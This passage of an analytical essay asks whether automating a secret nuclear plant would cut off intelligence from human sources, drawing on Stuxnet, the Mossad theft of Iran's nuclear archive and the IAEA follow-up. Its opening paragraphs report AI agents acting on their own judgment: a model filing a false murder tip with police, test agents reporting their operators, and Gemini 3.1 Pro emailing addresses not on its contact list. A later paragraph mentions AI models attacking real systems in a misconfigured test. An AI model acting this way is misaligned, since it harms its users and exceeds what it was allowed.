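Unpredictable behavior also makes operators trust AI less. After the false murder tip, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that "we must assume a model is compromised and contain it from the start", according to Entrepreneur's *Claude Submitted a Fake Homicide Tip to Police*. This is sensible advice for businesses, but a government with a secret plant could follow it too. If commercial models became known for reporting their users to the authorities, that government would have another reason to run its own model.

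Even an AI that reliably reported wrongdoing would need someone to report to. The agents in these tests usually wrote to domestic regulators, but at a secret nuclear plant the national authorities would be the offenders. The AI would have to contact the IAEA or a foreign government, and few states would knowingly buy a model that might do that. It would also need the right address, and Gemini 3.1 Pro sent some of its reports to official-sounding addresses that were not on its contact list.

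It is also unclear who would be held responsible for an AI system's false accusation. The Times of Israel pointed out that Pennsylvania's law against false reports to the police applies to "a person". A false report of a hidden bomb program could do far more harm than a false murder tip, especially if it reached a government already considering an attack.

An AI could instead alert only its developer, whose staff would check the conversation before deciding whether to tell a government. That would probably prevent many false alarms and keep the decision with people. But it would work only if the model could reach its developer, and an open-weight model that a state ran on its own isolated computers could not.

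## Computer intrusion and stolen records as substitutes for human sources

Even if the AI at a secret plant never informed on its operators, a foreign intelligence service might be able to read the plant's files. An automated plant would depend on software, networks and logs, all of which a rival can break into. A state that replaced its workers with machines might therefore swap one source of leaks for another. The Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's Natanz enrichment plant and Israel's 2018 theft of Iranian nuclear records give some idea of how well computer intrusion and stolen records could substitute for human sources.

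### Stuxnet and its reported human helper

Stuxnet was malicious software that sabotaged centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant. Most experts believe the United States and Israel created it, though neither has admitted this. Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at the plant in late 2009 or early 2010, according to *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010). That was more than a tenth of the most it had ever installed there. But up to 10 percent of Iran's centrifuges broke each year anyway, and bad manufacturing could explain some of the losses. The plant's output of enriched uranium rose over the same months.

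Estimates of the delay to Iran's program range from months to years. In *The technopolitics of cybersecurity*, Aanonsen (2025) cites an estimate that more than a thousand centrifuges were destroyed, but warns that the public record depends on opaque and selectively available sources.

Stuxnet, built to sabotage the Natanz plant, also shows what outsiders could learn about the plant and which systems they could reach. The software reached the plant's control systems even though they had no internet connection. Its makers also seem to have known what control equipment the plant used, although Iran had never let IAEA inspectors examine that equipment closely enough to identify it. Nobody has publicly established how the makers knew this. If Chalker's claim to have helped lay the groundwork for the attack is true, some of the knowledge may have come from the Iranian scientists who informed the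 CIA.

A person also reportedly helped bring the software in. In 2019 Yahoo News reported that a mechanic working secretly for Dutch intelligence had released it at Natanz, and its reporters believed he was Iranian. In January 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant named him as Erik van Sabben, a Dutch engineer who worked in Dubai for a company that serviced Iran's oil and gas industry. The Dutch had recruited him in 2005 at the request of the United States and Israel, according to Iran International's *New Revelations Shed More Light On Sabotage Of Iran Nuclear Program*.

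Van Sabben may not have known what he was carrying. Erasmus School of Law's *The Stuxnet Operation* notes that de Volkskrant acknowledged this possibility, and that nobody can say with certainty that the Dutch service took an active part. The Dutch parliament's intelligence committee met two ministers about the newspaper's report and saw no reason to ask further questions, according to the Dutch House of Representatives' *Verslag van de commissie voor de Inlichtingen- en Veiligheidsdiensten*. The government has refused to discuss its services' methods in public, so the story still depends on journalists and their sources.

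Erasmus School of Law places the operation in 2007, about two years before the 1,000 centrifuges disappeared. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) summarizes the security specialist Ralph Langner's finding that Stuxnet was two weapons, and that the stealthier one came years before the other. Van Sabben may therefore have delivered only the earlier version. Albright and colleagues thought in 2010 that Natanz employees might have unknowingly brought the software in. Both explanations require someone with a legitimate reason to be near the plant.

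Stuxnet is good evidence that a rival can reach an isolated plant. It is weak support for the idea that computer intrusion can replace human sources, partly because the plant had been public knowledge since 2002 and the attackers did not have to find it.

### The archive that Israel took from Tehran

In January 2016 Mossad noticed that officials from Iran's Defense Ministry were collecting documents about the nuclear program from around the country and secretly taking them to a warehouse in southern Tehran. Two years later Israeli operatives broke in and took about half a ton of material, according to Israel Hayom's *How Mossad stole Iran's nuclear playbook*.

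The haul contained 55,000 pages and another 55,000 computer files on discs. Israeli officials estimate that this was a fifth of the archive. In January 2019 they briefed a group from Harvard's Belfer Center and showed it some of the documents. *The Iran Nuclear Archive* (Arnold, Bunn and colleagues, 2019) describes what the group learned about Project AMAD, the weapons program that Iran ran until 2003. Iran's leaders had approved a plan to make five nuclear weapons and carry out an underground test, and more than a dozen foreign experts had helped with the program.

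In 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's weapons work never got beyond feasibility studies and acquiring some relevant skills. The archive indicates this was wrong. By the time Iran ordered a halt in late 2003, it had finished a weapon design and was preparing to manufacture weapons, although it had hardly any centrifuges running to enrich the uranium.

American and other intelligence services had missed much of this despite having many sources in the program. The United States and Israel knew of a tunnel at Parchin, a military site near Tehran, but had not recognized that it was for making weapon parts. In earlier cases, outsiders had often needed an insider to explain such a site. The archive also contained plans for the Fordow enrichment plant, which had by then been publicly known for about nine years, and showed that Iran had originally intended it to make weapons-grade uranium.

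The archive revealed less about the production of fissile material. Arnold and colleagues judge that intelligence services and inspectors had already uncovered nearly all of Iran's efforts to produce it. One exception was Varamin, a secret pilot plant for uranium conversion that had closed about 14 years before the theft. Israel learned of it only from the stolen documents. The records also show that Project AMAD was working on its own centrifuges, but Arnold and colleagues knew of no evidence of where it did so.

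Most of the documents stop in the mid-2000s, so they contain little about what Iran has done or intended since. Israel Hayom says the archive also led Israel to Turquzabad, a warehouse in Tehran, which is puzzling because Iran stored nuclear equipment and material there only from 2009. A few later documents may have mentioned the warehouse, or Israel may have had another source it preferred not to disclose.

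Iran called the idea that it would leave such records in a warehouse "laughably absurd". Arnold and colleagues could not prove the documents were authentic because their group had no forensic experts or Farsi readers. They still found the archive convincing because it was so detailed and matched what was already public.

### How the IAEA followed it up

Israel gave the IAEA a full copy of the archive it had taken. It also helped the agency pick out documents about nuclear material, because its inspectors investigate nuclear material rather than weapons development. According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the archive was only part of the evidence for the agency's later assessment, which drew on all the safeguards information available to it.

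The inspectors may have lost some of that evidence because of publicity. Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu announced the theft in April 2018 and told the United Nations about Turquzabad in September. Satellite images show that Iran removed a large amount of material from the warehouse in the months between. By the time inspectors arrived in 2019, it was largely empty.

They found man-made uranium particles there anyway. In 2020 they found more at Varamin and at Marivan, a former explosives test site the agency had already known about, according to Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*. The agency also used satellite images to trace containers moving in and out of Turquzabad from 2010 to 2018. Outsiders could make little of those movements until someone told them what the warehouse was for. The particles strongly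 support the archive's account of these places, though they cannot authenticate every document in it.

In May 2025 the IAEA concluded that Varamin, Marivan and a third site had belonged to an undeclared nuclear program that lasted until the early 2000s. The Jakarta Post's *IAEA report spells out past secret nuclear activities in Iran* (2025) says the agency was still seeking explanations for uranium traces at two of the four sites it had investigated. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Is Cause for Concern* stresses that the agency found no evidence of a current secret program.

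The IAEA's board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations on June 12, 2025, more than seven years after the theft. Israel began bombing the next day. A year later, the agency reported that the questions about undeclared material and sites remained unresolved.

Iran had been stealing records too. The IAEA obtained conclusive evidence that Iran had acquired the agency's confidential documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Intrusion can therefore help a state keep its secrets as well as help others expose them.

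### What records can and cannot replace

Good records can be more accurate than a witness. Operating logs from Dimona, for example, might have shown how much of the plutonium Vanunu saw was newly made. An automated plant would probably log far more than Dimona did, and software can copy those logs without a witness's errors of memory or understanding.

Stealing records still requires knowing whose records to take. Israel had been watching Iran's nuclear program for many years before it noticed the documents being moved. Israel Hayom does not say how Mossad noticed, so a human source may have been involved there too. Neither the archive theft nor Stuxnet shows that a rival could discover an unknown program through its computers.

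Analysts also cannot ask records follow-up questions. Arnold and colleagues list many questions that the archive left open, including how Iran hoped to buy highly enriched uranium abroad, for which it had set aside a budget. A defector from the right office might have explained that quickly. The archive did reveal a decision by Iran's leaders, but an old decision is a poor guide to what the same government will do next.

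The size of a stolen archive can also be a problem. JNS's *Nuclear experts* quotes David Albright doubting that even the Israelis had read everything they took. AI could help a great deal, since it can search and translate documents much faster than people can, but it could also make forgery easier. The Iranian archive included paper binders and photographs of real places, whereas an automated plant might produce only electronic logs, which are harder to authenticate.

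Israel continued to use human sources after it had the archive. In August 2025 Iran announced that it had executed a nuclear scientist for passing information to Mossad, and state television broadcast what it called his confession, in which he said he had reported on Fordow and Natanz. Tom Warrick, an American analyst quoted in *How Mossad's 'Foreign Legion' Breached Iran's Nuclear Program* (Taqi, 2025), cautions that such charges may be a search for scapegoats. But Israeli officials have described using many local agents that year, which suggests that they saw stolen records and computer intrusion as additions to human sources.

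### What automation would change

Automation would give a rival more to steal. Machines that diagnose faults and plan repairs need continuous data about the plant, and a manager supervising it from elsewhere would need a remote link. The state would also depend more on outside suppliers of robots and software, who might hold useful records. Schneier quotes Langner as saying that almost every industrial or military site with such control systems relies on contractors.

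A small staff might also be slower to notice an intrusion. According to Aanonsen, operators saw readings that looked normal during the Stuxnet attack, and managers blamed the broken centrifuges on human error. With nobody on the plant floor, false readings could go unchallenged for longer.

On the other hand, a government building a new plant in secret could keep its computers off outside networks and use AI to watch for intruders. It would also have fewer employees and visitors who could carry anything in, knowingly or not. If van Sabben did what de Volkskrant reported, he had the kind of access that automation would reduce but not eliminate as long as the plant still needed contractors.

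A plant with no outside connection is harder to maintain. When a robot fails, the supplier cannot help remotely, so either a specialist has to visit or the plant's own staff have to fix it. Unless its machines could maintain themselves, a state would have to choose between admitting more people and allowing more connections.

In *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare*, Jon Lindsay argued that attacks as complex as Stuxnet are harder to carry out, and defense more feasible, than people generally assumed. He also thought that cyber capabilities slightly increase the advantage of strong states over weak ones. The first point may be weaker now that AI does some of the skilled work. The second still seems plausible, and it suggests that a small state would have more to fear from American or Israeli hackers than a major power would.

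The evidence from 2026 does not settle whether AI will help intruders or owners more. Anthropic's misconfigured security test showed that AI models can attack real systems on their own, but those systems were on the internet. An attacker would have to reach the computers in a properly isolated plant before skill at breaking into software was of any use. AI companies can sometimes obstruct attackers who use their models, as Anthropic has done, but they could not obstruct an intelligence service that used its own.

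AI might help more with finding a plant in the first place. A rival that had already broken into the computers of a government's ordinary offices could have AI search budgets, power contracts and purchasing records for signs of a project nobody had suspected. That would substitute for an insider's first warning, but no case involving a nuclear program is publicly known.

How much digital access could make up for lost human sources also depends on whether the two are independent. Suppose, hypothetically, that a rival has a 40 percent chance of learning what a suspected plant makes from people and an independent 30 percent chance of learning it from computers. Its chance of learning it from at least one of them is 58 percent. If automation removed the human sources and left the digital chance unchanged, the total would fall to 30 percent. If the extra data and connections doubled the digital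 chance, the total would instead rise slightly, to 60 percent. But if half of the original digital chance had depended on someone who could enter the plant, and automation removed that person too, only 15 percent would remain.
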